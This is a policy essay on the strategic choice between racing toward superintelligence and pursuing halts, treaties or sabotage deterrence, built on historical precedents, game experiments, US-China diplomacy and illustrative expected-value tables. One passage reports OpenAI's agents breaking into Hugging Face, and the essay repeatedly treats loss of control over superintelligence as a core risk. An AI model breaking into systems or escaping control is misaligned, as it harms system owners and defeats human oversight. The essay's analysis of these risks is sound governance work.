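Suppose k is 10%. If B has a 90% chance (u) of not building the AI within a year anyway, q is 91% for a one-year halt. For a ten-year halt, u might be only 20%, which would make q 28%. These figures are invented, but they show that a short halt requires hardly any trust, while a long one depends mostly on k. If diplomacy raised k to 60%, q for the ten-year halt would rise to 68%.

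### The atom bomb and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues on the American atomic bomb project whether an explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who led the project's laboratory in Chicago. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled deciding that nobody should make the bomb unless calculations firmly ruled this out. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis," he wrote, than to run a chance of ending mankind. Even with Hitler as B, Compton's VB was above 0, the value set for the end of mankind.

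The physicists kept working on the bomb while they looked for the answer. Hans Bethe soon found that ignition was extremely unlikely, and the project tested its first bomb in July 1945. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, did not complete a formal report until August 1946. They found that burning air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it, but recommended further work. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported that he would have stopped at a risk of about three in a million. Bethe objected in 1976 that there was never a probability to weigh, because ignition was impossible.

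As in a suicide race, the disaster would have hit the winner and the loser alike, and at least one of the people in charge said he would rather lose the war than take the risk. But the physicists could calculate the risk, and nobody can do that yet for a superintelligence. We also don't know what Compton would have done if the risk had come out at one in a thousand.

Stopping would not have been enough in that case, because a German bomb would also have ignited the atmosphere. The Americans would have had to show the Germans their calculation in the middle of a war. The Germans might have listened. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Werner Heisenberg couldn't promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea that the earth might turn into a glowing star under his rule.

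The project also shows that a race can outlast the reason for it. The Americans feared a German bomb, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building one in time for the war, and in late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission learned that it had no serious bomb program. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the first bomb test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

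### Germ weapons and mirror bacteria

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for any other country. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own program, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

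The treaty did not provide for inspections, so cheating was fairly safe. Some Soviet officials also believed the Americans were cheating. American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports about weapons research, and the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff later argued that this deception may have encouraged the Soviet program.

This is the best precedent for people who doubt that restraint spreads, but it differs from the AI case in two ways. Nixon gave up little, because the US kept its nuclear weapons and the army doubted how useful germs were in battle. A country that gave up superintelligence while its rival learned to control one could lose far more. On the other hand, Soviet leaders thought they could keep their germs in the laboratory, so they had something to gain by cheating. If they had expected any stockpile to kill them too, they would have had no reason to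 build it.

Mirror bacteria are a more hopeful case. Many of the molecules of life come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same form of each. Scientists could in principle build a bacterium with all of these molecules reversed. Immune systems might not recognize it and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. The group, which included some who had earlier hoped to make one themselves, thought it was at least ten years away.

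The proposal depends on scientists and their funders, not on a treaty. At meetings in 2025, researchers broadly agreed not to create a whole mirror-image organism, but disagreed about which steps toward one to rule out, such as making a mirror-image ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins).

Mirror bacteria, like a superintelligence that nobody can control, would endanger whoever made them, and scientists warned of the danger before anyone had made them. But companies don't earn billions from partial progress toward mirror bacteria, and militaries don't expect to win wars with them. It is also fairly easy to separate work on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines, from work on the living bacteria. Separating useful AI from AI that can help build its successor is much harder.

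In these cases, the parties' expected gains seem to matter more than the severity of the danger, which fits Tan's model of a race.

### What people do in games

Role-playing games can also show how people behave in a race. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams act as governments and AI companies and decide how to develop and regulate increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and players needed international cooperation to avoid catastrophe. They often reached agreements but had trouble making them robust, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

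The facilitators also designed the rules and judged the results of the players' moves, so the games don't measure how often real governments would cooperate. They are more useful for showing where an agreement might break down. For example, cybersecurity was repeatedly critical, because a team that can steal a rival's model doesn't need to develop its own.

Economists and biologists have run more controlled experiments on simpler games. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each student in a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, the students could each pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept the rest of their money. Otherwise, they had a fixed probability of losing it all.

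| Chance of losing everything | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

A student who paid a fair share kept €20 if the group reached the target. At a 10% risk of disaster, paying nothing was worth €36 on average, so students had good reason not to pay. At a 90% risk, paying nothing was worth only €4 on average if the group failed, yet half of the groups still failed. So even people who know that disaster is very likely don't always manage to avoid it together.

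Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that cooperation also depends on whether people know where the danger begins. When the players knew exactly how much they had to contribute to prevent a disaster, they nearly always contributed enough. When they knew only a range, cooperation collapsed. AI developers face similar uncertainty, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people can't control it, and each developer can hope that its next model is still safe. An agreement could help by setting a limit well below the likely danger point, so that everyone knows when somebody has crossed it.

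The number of players matters too. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) had people choose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, but each person earned less the further their own number was above the lowest. If all chose 7 they each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1 they each earned $0.70. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice soon fell to 1 and stayed there. Most pairs who kept the same partner settled on 7. A suicide race resembles this game because the least careful player decides everyone's result. Two governments that each control their own companies may therefore be able to reach an agreement that a dozen separate companies could not.

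Unlike heads of state, students playing for a few dollars have no armies or secret services, and they can't gain power over the world by defecting.

### What Washington and Beijing say

CBS News reported that in September 2026, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Less than two weeks later, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump uses the term for AI in general, so a deal on "super intelligence" might not limit superintelligence as defined here.

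Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Trump told the summit there that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in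 military decisions that use AI. But neither side put that in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

So far, none of this limits what either country may build. A safety channel and a promise about weapons are both made on the assumption that development will continue. They still raise k slightly, because governments that talk about accidents can later talk about limits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on nuclear missiles nine years later, in 1972. A similar delay would be too long if superintelligence is only a few years away.

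China's leaders speak about loss of control more openly than Trump does. CBS News reported that Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June and said in July that countries had to work together to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that policymakers in Beijing had been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers described.

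In mid-November an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But the article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

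*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟, 2026), a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and calls loss of control a real risk. It argues that the proper response is to speed up AI governance, with warning systems, emergency plans and clear limits on what agents may decide, and never to refuse to develop AI. The commentary blames the incident on America's reliance on the market and its neglect of safety. Trump's side could draw the opposite lesson, that such powerful agents should at least be American.

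Beijing has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, also of the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that China's government sees them as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering". In November, a *New York Times* opinion piece predicted that China would soon panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the piece a work of fiction in *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*.

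The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's plan for pacing depends on keeping China behind. An American offer to slow down would be more convincing if the US gave something up, for example by slowing its own companies before anyone asked China to join.

Some specialists want to start with other measures. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown may not be the right way to approach Chinese companies and officials. She suggested that the countries share advice on cybersecurity and work together against terrorists who misuse AI. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own systems for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. This approach needs no trust between the countries. But each government would have to believe that its own AI might escape, and it would probably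 keep developing more powerful systems while it worked on safety.

### What the companies and the public want

The American companies say they would slow down together. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that in July more than 1,000 technology employees, including Amodei, asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI. In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, formerly of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

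None of them offered to stop alone. When Anthropic dropped its promise to halt, it argued that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused by itself, according to Prothom Alo. A company in a trust dilemma would behave this way, but so would one that wanted a reputation for caution without giving anything up. We can't tell which from their statements alone, but we could learn more by seeing whether a company accepts an outside limit that binds it before its competitors have signed.

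Chinese companies sound less worried. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Most Americans would accept slower AI progress. In a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for such limits, but Gallup also found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9% preferred speed. KJZZ reports that voters in both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centers in the 2026 midterm elections.

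These polls are weaker evidence for a halt than they seem, because the questions don't say that China would continue. Someone might want AI companies to wait but not want America to wait alone. The Chinese public probably puts less pressure on its government to slow down. Edelman, a public relations company that surveys trust in institutions, found in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

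### Who says that China is racing?

In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper ad with the words "America Must Win the AI War." At the time he led Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI and had a Pentagon contract. In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. According to Common Dreams, he also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

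His advertisement was part of a longer campaign. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarizes research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues on how American companies promoted the idea of a race with China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the general method as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The article traces American fears to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about a privacy scandal, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Scale AI and the software company Palantir called for more military spending on AI because of China, and won Pentagon contracts worth $249 million and up to $10 billion respectively. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an essay on beating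 China, then started an investment fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

A financial motive doesn't make a claim false, and Transformer accepts that some of these people sincerely believe what they say. (The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also supported groups that shaped American chip controls on China.) The research shows why Americans heard so much about a race, but we need evidence from China to judge whether China is racing.

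That evidence suggests that China wants to lead in AI but hasn't made superintelligence its goal. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race toward it. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), an article by 杨 (2026) in a Party periodical, describes AI as a tool of production and rejects the idea of building another kind of mind. According to the article, China's advantages are its electricity, its complete range of industries and the millions of practical problems in its factories. The government's "AI Plus" initiative similarly aims to bring AI into many fields, according to the Global Times. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

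This evidence is uncertain. The same essay says that China depends on others for high-end training chips, and a country that can't get enough chips may talk about factories because it has no better option. The essay also says China should move from following to leading. If Zhipu succeeds in making a model that trains itself, a Chinese company could approach superintelligence even if the government never decided to race.

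Lack of chips still counts toward u, though, since it slows B down whatever B wants. In Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, examines the other advantages that people expect to carry China past the US:

- **Researchers.** Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.
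- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use without advanced chips to run on it.
- **Data.** Companies in both countries start from much the same public internet. More of the progress now comes from later training on specialized data, an industry in which China is well behind.

Qian concludes that these advantages wouldn't let China turn an American slowdown into a consequential lead. That seems right for a slowdown lasting months. But over ten years China could build many chips of its own, as Trump expects it to do if the US stops selling to it. Her evidence therefore raises u much more for a short halt than for a long one.

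She also asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none of them had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, those who plan to get ahead first and slow down afterward will never slow down.

### Reading a rival's plans in one's own speeches

Much of what Americans say about China's plans comes from other Americans. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that "once the CCP wakes up to AGI" it would have a clear path to being competitive. He may be right, but he believed in AGI and was predicting the behavior of people who might not. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that the US "will lose the race to China" if it rushes AI rules into law, but he didn't show that China was racing toward the same thing.

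China can misread America in the same way. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman observed that December that such ideas had not yet much influenced American military or industrial policy, so a Chinese analyst who reported the recommendation as an American decision would have been wrong. But the report might have led Beijing to start its own program, which Americans could then cite as proof that they had been right.

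An official can avoid being misled about a rival by tracing each claim to its source. Chinese budgets, chip orders, data centers and instructions to officials are evidence about China, but an American advertisement isn't. What a government does should also count for more than its public warnings. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then violated it, and we can't infer from Xi's concern about loss of control what Chinese companies would do during an American pause.

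### Could anyone check that the others had stopped?

Katzke and Futerman think that countries could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI and wouldn't be part of a country's economy, and that verification has worked in the past under these conditions. This was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because the models that companies sell also help to build their successors, in data centers that serve ordinary customers. An inspector could see that a building's chips were busy without knowing whether they were being used to answer questions or to train the next model. Rendall and colleagues call AI a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

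The chips are easier to count because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a large share come from Taiwan. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, considers ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs or data centers. Some, such as satellite pictures, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, need little or no help from the suspected country. Others require the country to admit inspectors to its data centers and chip factories, or require chips that can report where they are and what they are doing.

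Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), think states could eventually combine six largely independent checks, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. A cheater would then have to defeat several at once. But some of the equipment still needs development, and each side would worry that the other's inspectors or devices might steal its secrets.

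Inspectors also have to find a secret project early enough for others to respond. If organizing a response takes six months, inspectors have 12 months to discover a project that takes 18 months to complete, but only three months to discover one that takes nine. The table shows the chance of discovering a project in time.

| Chance of discovery each month | Project takes 18 months | Project takes 9 months |
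| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 46% | 14% |
| 20% | 93% | 49% |

The faster AI research goes, the better the inspectors have to be. An inspection system that would work in 2027 might fail a few years later with the same staff and equipment, so countries that may someday want a halt have a reason to start building an inspection system before they agree on anything else. Imperfect inspection can still be useful, because a government that faces a 46% chance of discovery may decide that cheating isn't worth it, especially if it doubts that it could control the AI it built.

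Some promises are almost impossible to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, wartime commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds would satisfy the agreement Bessent described, and nobody outside the room could tell. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to enforce, but nothing Trump or Bessent announced in November includes such a limit or provides for inspectors.

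## Working out whether to race, with numbers

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the US builds a superintelligence because it prefers a 10% risk of losing control to a 20% risk that China builds one, and it rates the two outcomes as equally bad. But the example starts when the US is about to finish, so it is certain to win. Suppose instead that the US is still racing and has a 70% chance of winning. Racing then gives it a 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% chance of avoiding both outcomes, while holding back still gives it 80%, so the same government, with the same fears, should now hold back.

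A fuller test therefore needs the chance of winning, and it also needs values for outcomes that are neither a triumph nor a disaster.

### When holding back is worth more

Let w be the chance that A wins if it races, and assume for now that A and B have the same chance p of keeping control. Racing is then worth

p · [w · VA + (1 − w) · VB]

If A holds back, let h be the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, because B stops too or can't finish. As before, N is the value of that outcome. Otherwise B builds one. Holding back is worth

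(1 − h) · p · VB + h · N

As long as N is greater than p · VB, holding back is better when

h > p · w · (VA − VB) / (N − p · VB)

The numerator is how much A gains by racing B instead of letting B build alone. The denominator is how much better off A is if nobody builds than if B does.

The table uses VA = 1, VB = 0.2, w = 70% and N = 0.5. Like all the numbers in this section, these are illustrations, not estimates. They are there for the reader to replace with figures from the earlier steps on control, developers, outcomes and rivals.

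| Chance of control (p) | Worth of racing | Worth of letting B build | h needed for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.038 | 0.010 | 6% |
| 20% | 0.152 | 0.040 | 24% |
| 50% | 0.380 | 0.100 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.684 | 0.180 | Racing is always better |

If p is above about 66%, racing is better for A even if holding back would certainly stop everyone else from building, because the expected value of racing is higher than the 0.5 A gets if nobody builds.

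That last result depends heavily on N. A judge who sets N at 0.5 is indifferent between a world without superintelligence and a coin flip between A's rule and loss of control. Many people would refuse to stake everyone's lives on a coin flip, so their N is higher. If N is 0.9, the threshold for h at p = 50% falls from 70% to 35%, and at p = 90% holding back is worthwhile if h is above 70%.

An official who can't settle on one value of p can use her average, as long as her other numbers don't depend on which value is right. If she thinks 5% and 90% are equally likely, she should act as if p were 47.5% rather than plan only for the 90% case. At 47.5%, h has to be above about 66%.

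### What moves the answer

If h is 0, racing scores higher than stopping, 0.038 to 0.010, even when p is only 5%. Stopping is therefore the better choice only if it has some chance of working, though at this p a small chance is enough.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race. They find that certainty implausible, and add that a country can influence what its rival does. Their reply is strong if p is 5%, because a government that is 90% sure its rival will finish should still hold back. It is weaker if p is 50%, because the government should then race if it is at least 30% sure.

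The next table starts from p = 5% and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | h needed for holding back |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6% |
| N is 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 31% |
| VB is −0.5 instead of 0.2 | 10% |
| A is certain to win | 8% |
| Racing halves p, from 5% to 2.5% | 2% |

The value of N matters most here. Someone might set it as low as 0.1 because they expect the world to go badly without superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two other reasons that supporters of racing give. The first is that an AI that cured diseases and made people richer would do more good the sooner it arrived. The second is that researchers may need to study more capable systems to learn how to align them, so a halt to AI development could also delay safety research. People who want a halt should say which research could continue during it. They can also argue that controllable tools could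 provide many of the cures, which would raise N.

Fear of the rival raises the threshold only modestly. With VB at −0.5, the judge would rather lose control than live under B, but the threshold rises from 6% to just 10%, because B would probably lose control too. Two officials who disagree bitterly about China could therefore agree on what to do if they both thought p was 5%.

If holding back would make B safer, A may have a reason to do so even when B is sure to continue. With h at 0, holding back is worth 0.2 times B's chance of control when it builds alone. This is more than the 0.038 from racing if B's chance is above 19%, which is 3.8 times its 5% chance in a race. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues' model where racing halves p, B's chance would only double to 10%, so A should still race. But if the judge valued B's rule at 0.5, B's chance would need to rise by a factor of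 only 1.7, so doubling it would be enough to justify holding back.

### Five courses of action

Governments have other options besides racing and giving up. The next table compares five that people recommend, with VA, VB, w and N as before. The three aimed at stopping the rival all have an assumed 30% chance of success, to make the comparison easier to follow.

| Course | Assumption | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
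| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 70% chance of winning | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Lead, then slow down near the end | Chance of winning falls to 60%, but A has a 12% chance of fixing a control method that would have failed | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Offer a conditional treaty | 30% chance that B accepts and complies; otherwise A races | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Threaten sabotage | 10% chance of a war as bad as loss of control; otherwise a 30% chance that nobody builds, or else a race | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
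| Stop alone | 30% chance that nobody builds; otherwise B does | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At 5%, every alternative is worth more than twice as much as racing, and at 90% racing is worth more than any of them. So someone who recommends racing has to believe that p is high, that N is low, or that nothing is likely to stop the rival, and it is reasonable to ask them which.

#### Leading, then slowing down

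Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety has its largest advantage over racing when p is low, because a pause can then improve safety the most and A risks little by becoming less likely to win. When p is 50%, A loses about as much from its lower chance of winning as it gains in safety.

He also wanted Washington to use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. China would have to let the US reach superintelligence without attacking first. The US would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime, or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Washington would also have to want the regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence is aligned. Each condition makes the plan less likely to succeed, so a judge who favors it should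 lower the 60% or the 12%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with a happier ending in which developers pause at the last minute to solve alignment. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that this was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. Security staff at AI companies had told him that Chinese spies had probably got into their networks already and could take what they wanted. If B can steal A's model during the week A pauses, A has no lead to use for alignment work.

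#### A conditional treaty or moratorium

A government that offers to stop only if its rival does can still race if the rival refuses, so the offer beats stopping alone in every column of the table and is the only course that beats racing when p = 50%. But A may lose time while it negotiates. If the talks lowered its chance of winning from 70% to 60%, the offer would be worth 0.39 at p = 50%, barely better than racing.

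The bigger danger is that B signs and then secretly builds a superintelligence. Let c be the chance that it succeeds. Signing is better than racing if

(1 − c) · N + c · p · VB > p · [w · VA + (1 − w) · VB]

With the same values, A can tolerate a 94% chance of successful cheating if p is 5%, but only 30% if p is 50%. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be "far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible, because both sides would lose so much in a race. They are right if control is unlikely, but a government that thinks it has a 50% chance of control needs much more reliable verification.

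Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare, which found that inspectors who see enough to catch a cheater often see military secrets too. Countries may then prefer an arms race. Katzke and Futerman think governments would accept some leaks to prevent a superintelligence, and could reduce them by keeping the largest training computers away from those that run military AI.

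Several groups have proposed what such an agreement should contain. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It includes no procedure for deciding when these conditions have been met.

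The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, drafted a full treaty the next month. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, track the chips, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. People would keep access to today's safe applications. MIRI believes the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but admits that better AI methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist. In the formula's terms, MIRI claims that c would be low among countries that comply with the inspections.

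The ban on research is partly meant to keep data centers from becoming harder for inspectors to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses MIRI's draft as its example, gives the case of methods for training one AI across many separate sites. If researchers perfected these, a country could replace one large data center with many small ones, which would be harder to find. But a research ban is hard to enforce, because a scientist can work on an idea without a large number of chips. The proposed solution is a technical body with staff from some of the countries that signed, because none of them would trust the others to police themselves.

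A treaty can also let its members leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the US and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, as perhaps its closest precedent. That treaty had a 15-year term, which the two sides could agree to extend by five years. Either side could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests".

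The option to leave can make a halt more valuable to someone who is unsure about p. Take the official who thinks 5% and 90% are equally likely, and suppose research during the halt would tell her which is right. If p turned out to be 5%, she would keep the halt, worth 0.5. If it turned out to be 90%, she would leave and race, worth 0.68. On average this gives her 0.59, compared with 0.50 for a permanent halt and 0.36 for racing at once. The notice period gives the other members time to respond to a country that leaves openly, though it doesn't help against one that cheats.

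Supporters of a moratorium disagree about how to punish cheating. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 article that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman, who quote him, think governments that understood the danger would rarely need such threats, because none would gain by cheating if it trusted the others to comply. This is true of governments that think p is low, but one that puts its own p at 90% might gain a great deal by cheating.

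#### Deterrence by sabotage

Two months after his advertisement about winning the AI war, Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The paper sets out a way to prevent anyone from winning, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each country knows that its rivals would sabotage any project about to give it a superintelligence, so none tries. The three men write that they are describing a situation that may soon exist between the major powers, and deny calling for attacks.

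Countries could start with spies and cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only if those failed. To keep a small attack from turning into a war, the three suggest that governments agree on which projects are too dangerous, allow AI-assisted inspections, and build data centers far from cities.

This plan has the advantage of not requiring the rival's consent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what it does require, including clear red lines that others can monitor and a rival with both the ability and the will to attack. A project's security would also have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but poor enough for foreign governments to see its progress and sabotage it. Kokotajlo's conversations suggest that American companies' security is already poor enough for foreign governments to do this. Governments may also be too slow to develop methods of sabotage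 in time.

The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that governments would believe the threat. To believe it, each would have to take superintelligence seriously, know that the others did, and expect them to act. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A superintelligence is harder to define than a bomb, so a government that didn't want a confrontation could tell itself that a rival's project wasn't a superintelligence.

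thezvi also asks what a few months of sabotage would achieve. As with a short lead, a few extra months would add little to the chance of finding a method of control. To delay a project by ten years with attacks that each cost it four months, a rival would need thirty successes. The plan could therefore buy time for negotiations, but it isn't much of a substitute for them. A judge who thinks sabotage would work only once or twice should replace N with something close to the value of racing a few months later.

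The risk of war counts against the threat most when control is fairly likely. At p = 50%, the threat is better than racing only if its risk of causing a war as bad as loss of control is below about 9%. But racing could also provoke a war. If both carry a 10% risk, the threat is slightly better, at 0.37 compared with 0.34 for racing.

#### Stopping alone

Stopping unilaterally makes sense mainly for someone who thinks control is nearly hopeless. If B continues, A loses 0.028 by stopping when p is 5%, but 0.28 when p is 50%.

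Stopping first could be better than making an offer if it made B more likely to stop too, as Representative Casar expects an American pause to do. In the table, an offer with a 30% chance of success is worth 0.18 at p = 5%. Stopping first would be worth as much if it raised B's chance of stopping to 34%. At p = 50%, it would have to raise that chance to 79% to match the offer, and it's hard to believe that stopping first could do that.

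A one-year halt needs less trust than a ten-year one, but researchers also learn less during it. Suppose B is as likely to keep to the halt as in the earlier example (90% for one year and 20% for ten), and safety researchers again have a 5% chance of finding a method each year. Suppose also that a superintelligence would arrive in two years without a halt, and that the race resumes as before when a halt ends. Racing at once is then worth 0.07. The table shows what a halt is worth, counting only the better odds of control afterward.

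| Length of halt | B is 10% likely to agree and comply | B is 60% likely to agree and comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ten years | 0.11 | 0.24 |

A country could gain a little by stopping for a year on its own. It would gain much more from a long halt, but only if diplomacy worked.

All five courses allow countries to share safety research. Rendall and colleagues think that countries might manage to share it even if every other agreement failed, and that sharing would make whoever finished first more likely to know how to align the system. At p = 5%, doubling both countries' chance of control adds 0.038 to the value of racing, while making A certain to win adds only 0.012. Even a government that insists on racing should therefore want to share its safety research, unless VB is negative.

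### Comparing racing only with surrender

The usual mistake in this step is to assume that the only alternative to racing is to stop with no chance that the rival stops too. With h at 0 and p the same whoever builds, racing is the better choice whenever the judge prefers A's rule to B's and there is any chance of control, so the speaker can reach that conclusion without knowing anything about AI.

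The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, came close to this in its reply to the statement on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report its view that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, the institute cited a plan announced by Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. That is a good reason to lower h. But the statement called for a ban on superintelligence, not for the US to stop while others continued, and we can't tell from Wu's plan how Beijing would answer an offer that bound both countries.

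Opponents of the race make the reverse mistake when they compare racing with a treaty that everyone signs and keeps, which amounts to setting h at 100%. People do this when they quote MIRI's belief that its treaty would be technically sufficient but leave out its admission about political will.

A listener can catch either mistake by asking the speaker which alternatives they considered and what chance of success they gave each one. A speaker who thinks a treaty has no chance should be able to explain why even a conditional offer would fail, and what would be lost by trying.
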